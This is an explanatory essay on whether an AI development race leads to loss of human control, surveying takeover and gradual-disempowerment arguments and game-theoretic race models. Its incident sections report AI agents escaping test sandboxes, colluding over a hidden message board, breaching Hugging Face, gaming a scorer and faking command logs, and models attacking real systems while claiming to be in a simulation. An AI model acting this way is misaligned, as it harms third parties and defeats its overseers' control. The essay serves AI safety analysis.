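# Blocking Unsafe AI Systems: Whether a Development Race Leads to Loss of Human Control

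## The argument and the terms it uses

Many people who work on AI safety argue, roughly, that competition pushes developers to deploy AI systems before anyone knows they are safe, and that one sufficiently dangerous system could cause people to lose control of AI. They conclude that somebody must be able to stop developers from using such systems.

The argument is about frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In race-based development, several companies or states each try to reach more capable AI systems before the others.

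OpenAI's leaders now share the concern about racing. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that they would rather never build superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) than give up human control over the future by building it. As Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want developers to agree on shared limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind, and they say that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". They also credit competition with driving progress, giving people choice and helping to prevent a concentration of power. They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers keep to it, what would happen to one that did not,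 or whether anyone should be able to overrule a developer.

### From training to release

To train a frontier model, a developer adjusts the model's weights, a huge set of internal numbers, until the model predicts text well. The developer then trains it further by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring process rewards success. Safety checks can start during training. OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

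Testing takes place both during and after training. Testers measure what the model can do, how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave, and how well its safeguards hold up. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff estimate the probability and severity of harm from several sources, including loss of control, before deployment. The results can change the terms of a release. In *Path to Astra*, also from September 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, largely unsupervised. OpenAI required stronger safeguards for release rather than shelving the model.

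Internal use means running a model inside the company that made it, for example to write code or do research, before or without any release. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable successors, would happen through internal use. Deployment means putting a trained model to use, either for selected customers (a limited release) or for the public. In either case the weights usually stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still change or withdraw the model. If the developer publishes the weights (open weights), anyone can run and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

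OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) matches safeguards to these stages. During research, the company contains models in sandboxes, which are isolated computing environments. For internal use, it tests their alignment and monitors them closely. After release, it tries to protect against misuse and misalignment at scale. Misalignment is a model's pursuit of aims that its developers and users did not intend.

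But a model can cause harm before it is released. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026) describes internal cybersecurity tests, run with reduced safeguards, in which some of the company's models got past the controls meant to isolate them. The models compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, as well as systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. An official who could only stop public releases could not have intervened, so the value of a power to block depends heavily on which stage of development it covers.

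### The premises

A system is unsafe if using it carries a greater risk of severe harm than a stated standard allows, given its abilities, aims and safeguards. The same model may meet the standard with its safeguards on and fail it with them off. Two regulators who agree on every fact about a model can still disagree about whether it is unsafe, because they may apply different standards.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down AI systems, or can do so only by making very large sacrifices. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines it similarly, covering both people passively ceding control and AI systems actively undermining it. Loss of control comes in degrees, and not every case would be a catastrophe.

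A power to block is a body's ability to prevent, halt or reverse the use of an AI system against its developer's wishes. A company's own veto therefore doesn't count. For example, OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety and security committee that can halt releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy group, cites testimony from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that it twice formally requested a delay. The committee is a check on OpenAI, but it doesn't restrain OpenAI's rivals.

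With these terms the argument has five premises:

1. Some AI systems could cause loss of control.
2. Competition rewards developers for using systems before they know them to be safe.
3. One unsafe system can be enough, whatever careful developers do.
4. Developers will not reliably hold back on their own.
5. A power to block is feasible and would do more good than harm.

The conclusion is that a safe future requires such a power.

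Premise 1 is easy to accept as a possibility, but its probability is hard to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, records that abilities which could undermine human control have improved in tests. However, it finds too little evidence to determine reliably whether and how today's abilities and tendencies would scale up to a risk of losing control. A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), rates the plausibility of such scenarios as weak but recommends monitoring the abilities that would enable them.

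*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) is a standard source for premises 2 and 3. It describes competitive pressures that could drive people to deploy AI unsafely even though this serves nobody's interest. It also notes that when many groups hold a dangerous technology, the least risk-averse group may determine the outcome for everyone. In the paper's example, a research team publishes an AI system with biological research abilities in the hope of saving lives, and someone then repurposes it to make a weapon. This example involves misuse, and applying it to loss of control requires the further assumption that a system that escapes its owner's control could also overcome everyone else's defences.

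Premise 4 concerns unilateral restraint, a developer's or state's decision to hold back without assurance that rivals will do the same. OpenAI's September pause shows that this happens, but the premise requires only that some developer, at some point that matters, will decline to hold back. Premise 5 makes two claims, that a power to block can work and that its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and someone could accept either without the other.

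### Where the argument comes from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out an influential version of the racing premise in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a reading guide to part of the book, if several projects are close to building advanced AI and the winner stands to gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety for a better chance of winning. Bostrom proposed that projects collaborate, which is a milder remedy than a veto. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in the guide, doubted that the trade-off between safety and capability is so simple. If customers reward ethical companies, for instance, a firm might invest in safety out of self-interest.

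Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, ask how a society could make the mistake of deploying AI that it cannot survive. They call a system "prepotent" if its deployment would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and if no group of people could stop or reverse the change even by unanimous agreement. Such a system need not match people at everything; very fast self-replication or great skill at manipulating nations might be enough. They call a prepotent system "misaligned" if it would bring about conditions that humans could not survive, which is a much narrower use of the word than the usual one. They then sort the possible mistakes by what the developers knew and wanted.

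| Route to deployment | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncoordinated development | No single team is responsible for the dangerous system | One group's system acquires a missing ability from an algorithm that another group has published |
| Unrecognised prepotence | The developers do not see that the system is, or will become, unstoppable | The system's behaviour hides the full range of its abilities |
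| Unrecognised misalignment | The developers know the system is powerful but overestimate its alignment | The system deceives the people who check it |
| Involuntary deployment | The system gets out against the developers' wishes | An accident, a theft, or an escape by the system itself |
| Voluntary deployment | The developers deploy it anyway | Indifference, malice, or confusion caused by bad moral arguments |

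A deployed system that becomes prepotent later also counts, because the resulting loss of control may be much the same. Critch and Krueger hold that a race makes every route more likely. Teams that want to win divert resources from safety, which raises the risk of the first three. Security measures are harder to put in place in a hurry, which raises the risk of the fourth. The fifth could happen if a military or terrorist group in the race deploys its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors. Critch and Krueger present these routes as mistakes to avoid and do not predict that any of them will happen.

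In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made the argument that gives premise 3 most of its force: building a safe system does not by itself stop anyone else from building an unsafe one a few months later. ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks.) He supposed that within two years of one actor gaining the ability to destroy the world, five more would have it. He concluded that somebody must use an aligned AI for a "pivotal act" that prevents every other project from building an unaligned one. This would be an extreme form of the power to block, exercised by whoever first has such an AI. His usual example of a pivotal act is destroying all the specialised chips that AI runs on, which he says he does not advocate and uses only to convey the scale.

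In December 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, described the same difficulty from the point of view of a developer that wants to behave well, and called it the deployment problem. His account assumes that AI able to automate essentially all the human work of advancing science and technology could arrive this century, and that there is a significant risk such systems would have dangerous aims of their own. It also assumes that it may be hard to tell whether a given system has such aims, since training a model not to behave dangerously may only teach it to hide the danger until people can no longer stop it.

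Suppose a company has good reason to think it is about to build such a system. Deploying it hastily could cause a global disaster, but if the company waits, a less careful company or state may deploy a dangerous system first. Even if its own system turns out to be both powerful and safe, the company still has to decide what to do about everyone else's. Karnofsky compares the situation to a race through a minefield in which a single mine is big enough to endanger all the runners. Companies could rush even without a less careful rival, if each would prefer to go slowly but expects the other to be reckless.

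In principle, the company should deploy its system when the risk of not deploying exceeds the risk of deploying. To judge this, it must compare its own system's safety with how dangerous and how imminent its rivals' systems are. Both are hard to assess, and the company has an obvious bias towards thinking its own system is safer. Karnofsky finds the situation nerve-wracking even if a safe system takes only about 10 percent more effort than a dangerous one, because so many different players might skip the extra work.

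He hopes that at any given time cautious actors can collectively "contain" incautious ones, either by preventing the deployment of misaligned systems or by preventing deployed ones from causing a catastrophe. Cautious actors therefore cannot abstain from development, since that would probably leave the most powerful systems in incautious hands. They have to move fast enough that nobody can overpower them, but slowly enough not to cause the disaster themselves. He suggests that they work on alignment, test for and demonstrate dangers, make deals to avoid races, share information selectively, and deploy safe systems promptly to help with defence. He also suggests global monitoring, in which company promises would develop into regulation and treaties, and governments would watch for dangerous projects and block them, using methods that range from sanctions to cyberwarfare or even military attack.

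### How much the conclusion claims

People who accept the argument can mean different things by it. A strong reading is that racing makes loss of control nearly certain, while a weak reading is that racing makes it more likely than is acceptable.

The strong reading needs the first three premises in demanding forms. The systems that racing developers are likely to build must cause loss of control by default, which is a stronger claim than that some AI systems *could* cause it, and competition must keep pushing until somebody deploys one. Premise 3 then matters a great deal, because repetition can turn a modest risk into a large one. Suppose each new frontier system had a 5 percent chance of causing loss of control, independently of the others. After 20 systems, the chance of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, and after 60 it would be about 95 percent. The result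 depends on assuming that developers learn nothing from near misses and that safe systems do nothing to protect against unsafe ones.

Yudkowsky comes closest to the strong reading, but his pessimism comes mainly from how hard he thinks alignment is, not from racing. He thinks a powerful AI built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone, and that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that matters. He writes that having to succeed on that attempt would be a grave threat even with unlimited time. Anyone who adopts his near-certainty is therefore relying mostly on his view of alignment, and ending the race would not remove the difficulty he describes.

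The weak reading requires only that loss of control is a real possibility, that competition reduces care to some degree, and that one unsafe system is sometimes enough. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) take roughly this position when they class race dynamics as an "amplifier" that makes other risks more likely and more severe. Katzke and Futerman (2024) likewise argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence would increase the risk of losing control of it. *Superintelligence 28* includes a reason to expect no more than the weak reading claims. A team that neglects safety completely may win a worthless world, so in many models racers reduce their safety efforts without abandoning them.

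The weak reading needs a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, which the strong reading hardly needs. It also depends much more on premise 5. If disaster is nearly certain without a working block, almost any drawbacks of having one are acceptable. If racing adds a few percentage points to the risk of disaster, the drawbacks of the power to block have to be weighed against that added risk. Both readings still need premise 4, since there would be nothing to block if developers reliably held back.

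Premises 1 to 4 show that something has to change, but the word "requires" in the conclusion is justified only if the alternatives to a power to block fail. One alternative is pacing, the deliberate slowing of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, if developers could agree to it voluntarily and had adequate verification (ways for one party to check that another is keeping to the limit). Another is the second half of Karnofsky's containment, in which defenders stop a deployed dangerous system from doing catastrophic harm. Premise 5 does not help show that a power to block is necessary, because such a power could be both necessary and impossible, in which case the safe future could not be achieved.

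Even if a power to block unsafe AI systems is necessary, it may not be sufficient. Of the ways Critch and Krueger list that a dangerous system could be deployed, this power acts most directly on voluntary deployment, where a developer knows of the danger and goes ahead. If the developers have failed to recognise the danger, whoever holds the power has to see what they missed. Dealing with a stolen system requires better security and some way to reach the thief. When development is uncoordinated, there may be no single system to forbid until it is too late. Yudkowsky thinks joint restraint by the powerful actors would only postpone the deadline for solving alignment, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere.

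## What loss of control means and how it could happen

The argument's first premise is that some AI systems could cause loss of control, and whether it is true depends partly on how much has to go wrong before the term applies. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, point out that a chatbot evading one of its guardrails is technically a loss of control. So is a superintelligent agent that resists shutdown and acquires resources around the world. (An agent here is a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools.)

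Official definitions differ on whether loss of control has to be permanent. The International AI Safety Report, in the 2025 wording that Bollinger and colleagues quote, describes AI systems that "operate outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act does not necessarily treat the loss as irreversible. A US Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, gives a much longer list of what counts, including breaking operators' rules and pursuing goals other than theirs. Loss of control has already happened many times on a broad reading of the bill, but nobody has confirmed a case that meets the Safety Report's definition.

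In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) respond by treating loss of control as a matter of degree. They work at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. They placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly, and persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm once it has begun. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control.

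| Degree | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can contain fairly easily | In December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, asked to fix a routine bug, deleted and rebuilt a live system and caused a 13-hour outage |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Hypothetical: an agent keeps running on stolen accounts at many cloud companies, and stopping it means switching off services that hospitals and banks use |
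| Strict loss of control | Maximally severe and permanent harm | Hypothetical: human extinction |

Stix and colleagues used economic damage to approximate both severity and persistence. They set the upper limit of deviation at the level of damage that US officials use to identify national-level events, and they warn that none of the boundaries is exact. Because the scale measures outcomes, the same behaviour by the same model can fall into different degrees depending on the victim's defences. The scale also leaves out human disempowerment, which Stix and colleagues considered too uncertain to place. It therefore doesn't cover a future in which people survive but permanently lose their influence over events, although many researchers would count that as a catastrophe.

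### The sudden route

In the best-known scenario, a capable and misaligned system escapes its operators' control, and they cannot regain it. Several things have to happen in sequence for this to occur.

For people to lose control of an AI system, the system must have an aim that its developers did not intend, and their tests must fail to reveal it. The aim need not be hostile. If training rewards a model only for finishing tasks, the model may learn to finish them even when that means breaking rules. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more money, more computing power and nobody able to switch the system off.

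Next, the system needs access to the outside world. It might exploit a software flaw, but people may simply give it access. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's affordances (the things it could use, such as a web browser or a bank account) from its permissions (what its operators authorise it to do with them). Companies have commercial reasons to grant plenty of both, and a very advanced system might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

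The system then gathers passwords, money and accounts on rented computers, and makes copies of itself. Copying is difficult because a frontier model needs a lot of specialised hardware to run. An agent could instead leave the weights where they are and keep calling the model through its provider's service. Bollinger and colleagues expect this to become the more important possibility, since models increasingly rely on long reasoning while in use. That reasoning happens at a small number of cloud companies, so they are the best place to detect a runaway agent and presumably to cut it off. An agent built on open weights and running on private machines would be much harder to find.

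The last step, that people cannot reverse any of this, is the most doubtful. Copies in several countries could outlast a shutdown in any one of them, and the owners of a data centre may refuse to turn it off if hospitals depend on it. But defenders would have AI systems too. They would also control the electricity and the chips, so they could cut off the copies' computing power without finding every copy. The usual reply is that a system able to plan well would do nothing suspicious until it was too widespread or too useful to remove. This step rests on argument because nobody can safely run the experiment that would settle it.

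Stix and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that society will probably face such a threat eventually. They expect the world to enter a "state of vulnerability" as organisations give AI systems more access. In that state, some advanced system already has, or could get, what it needs to cause a loss of control, and either misalignment or an ordinary malfunction could trigger it. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues give no probability for any scenario, and their conclusion depends on AI abilities and access both continuing to grow.

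### The gradual route

People could also lose control without any system escaping. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, described one version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at achieving whatever people can measure, but much of what they care about is hard to measure. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, or to raise reported satisfaction than to help people live well. In his scenario, such systems come to run companies and governments, and the measures keep improving while the outcomes they were meant to track get worse. People notice that something is wrong, but the systems they would use to fix it have the same flaw, and human reasoning gradually loses its ability to compete.

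Christiano added that a gradual loss of control could end abruptly. Some systems may have learned during training that gaining influence is useful, and may behave well only while that is the best way to keep it. A war or natural disaster could then set off a cascade of failures among automated systems from which people never recover. The gradual route may therefore lead to the sudden one, because society would have spent many years giving these systems the access they needed.

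Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) puts more weight on competition. In its main story, companies adopt AI tools that do the work of managers. Firms that automate more of their management run faster and more cheaply, so they take business from firms that keep human executives. The automated firms increasingly trade with one another, and their production eventually uses up resources that humans need to survive, though nobody in the story wants this. Critch argues that no single company could change the outcome much by declining to automate, because a competitor would take over its customers.

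*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to politics and culture. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Once AI can fill those roles more cheaply, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. People can still vote and choose what to buy, but institutions were responsive partly because they needed people in these other ways too. The losses also reinforce each other, because companies with few human workers can lobby for laws that suit automated companies, and those laws further weaken people's economic position. As Bollinger and colleagues summarise the paper, small improvements in AI could be enough to cause a loss of control, without any system seeking power.

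Checking individual systems is unlikely to stop this. Imagine 1,000 banks that each replace their loan officers with an AI system. Every system makes fewer mistakes than the officers did, follows instructions, and has a working off switch. A regulator examining any one of them would be right to call it safe. But after all 1,000 banks have changed over, few people still know how to assess a loan, the systems set their terms in response to one another, and a bank that goes back to human officers cannot match its competitors' prices. People can still turn the systems off, but few would accept the consequences. Blocking one system during the changeover would have achieved little, because another bank would have taken the business. To prevent this, a regulator would need rules for the whole sector, such as a minimum number of decisions that people must keep making.

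A serious objection to the gradual route is that if AI systems do what their users want, users can ask them to warn of the problem and help organise against it. Critch would answer that firms would remain stuck even if they knew about the problem, because the first to hold back would still lose. But that is true of many collective problems, and governments have solved some of them. Some researchers also expect AI to spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

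Bollinger and colleagues nevertheless think that the version closest to present experience deserves attention first. They describe an agent that an institution deploys legitimately but that goes further than anyone intended, using only abilities AI already has. Drawing on 14 interviews with practitioners, they find that oversight weakens as agents prove useful. Operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the agent has done, and hand over decisions without meaning to. This supports the early part of the gradual route, but it does not show that people would be unable to take those decisions back.

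### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Evidence about the sudden route improved a good deal in the summer of 2026. Agents that OpenAI was testing breached Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI describes the breach as the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models.

OpenAI tested how well several of its models could attack software using ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. It ran the agents with reduced safeguards and meant to keep them in separate sandboxes, without contact with each other or the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. The test's builders had accidentally made some tasks impossible.

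Agents that got stuck began leaving messages for one another in a shared service for installing software. The fullest account of what followed is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, carried out the investigation with Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents also used flaws in the shared service to reach the internet. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials left exposed online, and the next day another ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. About 700 agents eventually took part in the attack.

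*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that within four hours the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags. This gave them a way to cheat on every task, so they did not need Hugging Face to get the answers. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained each flag. Their written reasoning shows that the most common motive for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, and the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

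Three of METR's findings bear directly on premise 1. First, the agents achieved things together that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have achieved alone. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. Second, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but over 90 percent of the 533 already on the message board quickly joined in. Third, the agents worked on falsifying the records of their own actions. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contain faked command results, though all the examples METR saw were small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

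OpenAI quotes some agents that called the activity unethical and left. A few agents took destructive steps to stop others from transferring private data. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead when another agent posted a "go" with a six-minute deadline. It treated the message as authorisation, although no human had approved the action.

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. OpenAI acknowledged in its first statement that Hugging Face's security team and AI agents had detected and stopped the activity on Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the breach had affected its data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents had turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full administrator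 access to a research cluster. An alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate. It connected its agents to the breach on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July.

OpenAI had earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent getting onto the internet without permission and using a message board. When heavy agent activity crashed the shared service in early July, the people handling the outage did not know what that sighting meant. They rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents soon set up a new board.

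The damage was limited. Dubach (2026), in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, reports that what the agents reached included internal credentials, a database, some code repositories and five customer datasets that appeared related to the test. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes to the software it shipped. The incident is a deviation on the scale that Stix and colleagues propose.

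Some experts think the breach happened simply because OpenAI built its test environment badly, and OpenAI's own figures partly support them. When the company repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, the tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also calculates that its system for monitoring models' written reasoning, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* replies that this was a misaligned AI going rogue, and that attempts to present it as anything else miss the point. The training records better support this view. During a training run that contributed to the main model, OpenAI found rising rates of both unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding systems, and training had rewarded some of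 that probing. Better containment would have prevented this breach but would not have removed the behaviour that led to it.

METR's investigation leaves open how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. These were not among the questions OpenAI agreed in advance. OpenAI also chose the dates. Three investigators had six days on site, could not query the main model, and had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) find these limits more frightening than the incident's details. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last.

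### Anthropic's incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported similar events. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) described three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models entered the systems of real organisations during tests. The company found a fourth in August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

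All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the systems they attacked were simulated. Anthropic withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment on 9 September, concluding that the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way to justify continuing and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

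In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a package containing harmful code on PyPI, a public site where programmers who use the Python language share software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic's researchers then reran the model from various points in the transcript, varying the evidence that the situation was real. Making it look more real hardly changed what the model did, although the model became more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

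The other models behaved differently. An internal research model identified its target as real and stopped, but it carried on in most of the reruns, so Anthropic suspects the good outcome was luck. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the company as part of the exercise. It was much less likely to proceed when given extra clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The fourth case, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, has been studied less.

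In several ways these incidents were milder than OpenAI's. Each run involved a single copy of a model, and Anthropic found no coordination, no attempt to hide evidence, and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 percent of the time, compared with roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. Still, Anthropic's pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. One of its newer monitors, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation. This assessment is Anthropic's own, but METR has agreed to investigate independently.

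A separate case suggests that misconfigured tests don't explain every incident. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

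These events make the early steps of the sudden route much more credible than they were at the start of the year. Models acted against their developers' intentions, escaped environments meant to contain them, and collected credentials and computing power. In June, Bollinger and colleagues wrote that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities this scenario requires. By September, Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reported that AI companies could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

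The later steps have not been demonstrated. OpenAI's summary of the incident does not mention any agent copying the main model's weights to outside computers. The attack on Hugging Face declined when many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and the company shut out the rest a day later. The models were also pursuing test scores, which limited the harm they had reason to do. A system with larger aims might be more destructive, but it would have to sustain those aims for much longer, and no system did so in these incidents.

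The fact that people contained every known case is also limited reassurance, because the record leaves out any incident that nobody has noticed. Anthropic's fourth case dates from January 2026 but was not discovered until August, even though the company had the complete transcript and had already searched for such cases once.

Evidence from everyday use is more plentiful but harder to interpret. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined over 183,000 chatbot conversations that users had shared publicly. Bollinger and colleagues report that it identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming, in which a model appeared to pursue hidden aims, between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number grew almost fivefold. Some of the growth may come from more people using agents and posting about the agents' strange behavior. Nearly all of these incidents would count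 as deviations at most.

### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Few experts think that the models of 2026 could cause a catastrophic loss of control. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but adds that those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research. Experts disagree mostly about later systems, and their views on those differ enormously.

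Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity below 0.01 percent. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, put it at 10 to 20 percent within thirty years. Yudkowsky is close to certain of disaster if developers keep to current methods. Estimates also depend heavily on the question. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, but a 46 percent chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

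Surveys give lower typical figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Another group, asked about the same outcome arising specifically from an inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 percent. The second outcome is a narrower case of the first and cannot be more likely, so the wording alone can apparently double an answer.

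In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The median AI specialist gave a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. Months of debate did little to narrow the gap. Neither group is clearly more reliable. People who study AI risk may have chosen the field because they were already worried, while the superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a year or two. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would progress. The specialists gave an 8.6 percent chance, and the superforecasters 2.3 percent, that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. Their estimates of danger depended partly on their expectations of progress,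 so they may have underestimated the danger too, though their error about progress doesn't prove it.

In a 2024 follow-up study by the same institute, worried and sceptical forecasters spent weeks in structured discussion. By the end, the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. For a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years, however, the medians were 40 and 30 percent. Much of the dispute, then, was about how soon AI could become powerful enough to cause such outcomes. The AI progress of 2025 and 2026 counts more against the sceptics' view of that timing than against their view of whether such powerful AI would be dangerous.

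Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that all such probabilities are too unreliable to guide policy. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there are no past AI catastrophes to count and no accepted theory that predicts how advanced AI will behave. The estimates therefore rest on personal judgement, and expressing them as numbers makes them look more precise than they are. The incidents of 2026 help a little by showing how often certain models misbehave in certain tests, but turning that into a chance of catastrophe still requires guesses about future abilities and safeguards and how well people would respond.

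Their criticism applies equally to confident low and high estimates. Premise 1 requires only that the possibility be serious enough to act on, not a precise figure, and people set very different thresholds for that. Even the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, if accepted, means about 30 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. Someone who considers the figure little better than a guess has no reason to accept that calculation, and will give more weight to whether people struggle to contain an AI system in the next few years.

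## Why a race makes developers accept more risk

The argument's second premise is that competition rewards developers for using systems before they know the systems are safe. A developer that caused a disaster would suffer from it too, so it isn't obvious how much danger a sensible one would accept to win. Researchers have tried to work this out with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, and more recently with an experiment.

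### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow the work down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the danger because the losers never finish their systems.

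Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity", which is Armstrong and colleagues' term for how much a team minds a rival succeeding. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.1, and enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values the other's success half as much as its own. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the other team can win by choosing one just below 0.5, which makes up for the leader's advantage. This gives it almost a 50 percent chance of success, worth almost 0.5 to it. Letting the leader win would give a 60 percent chance of a success it values at 0.5, which is worth only 0.3. The other team therefore undercuts the leader, the leader lowers its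 own safety level to get back in front, and the other team undercuts it again.

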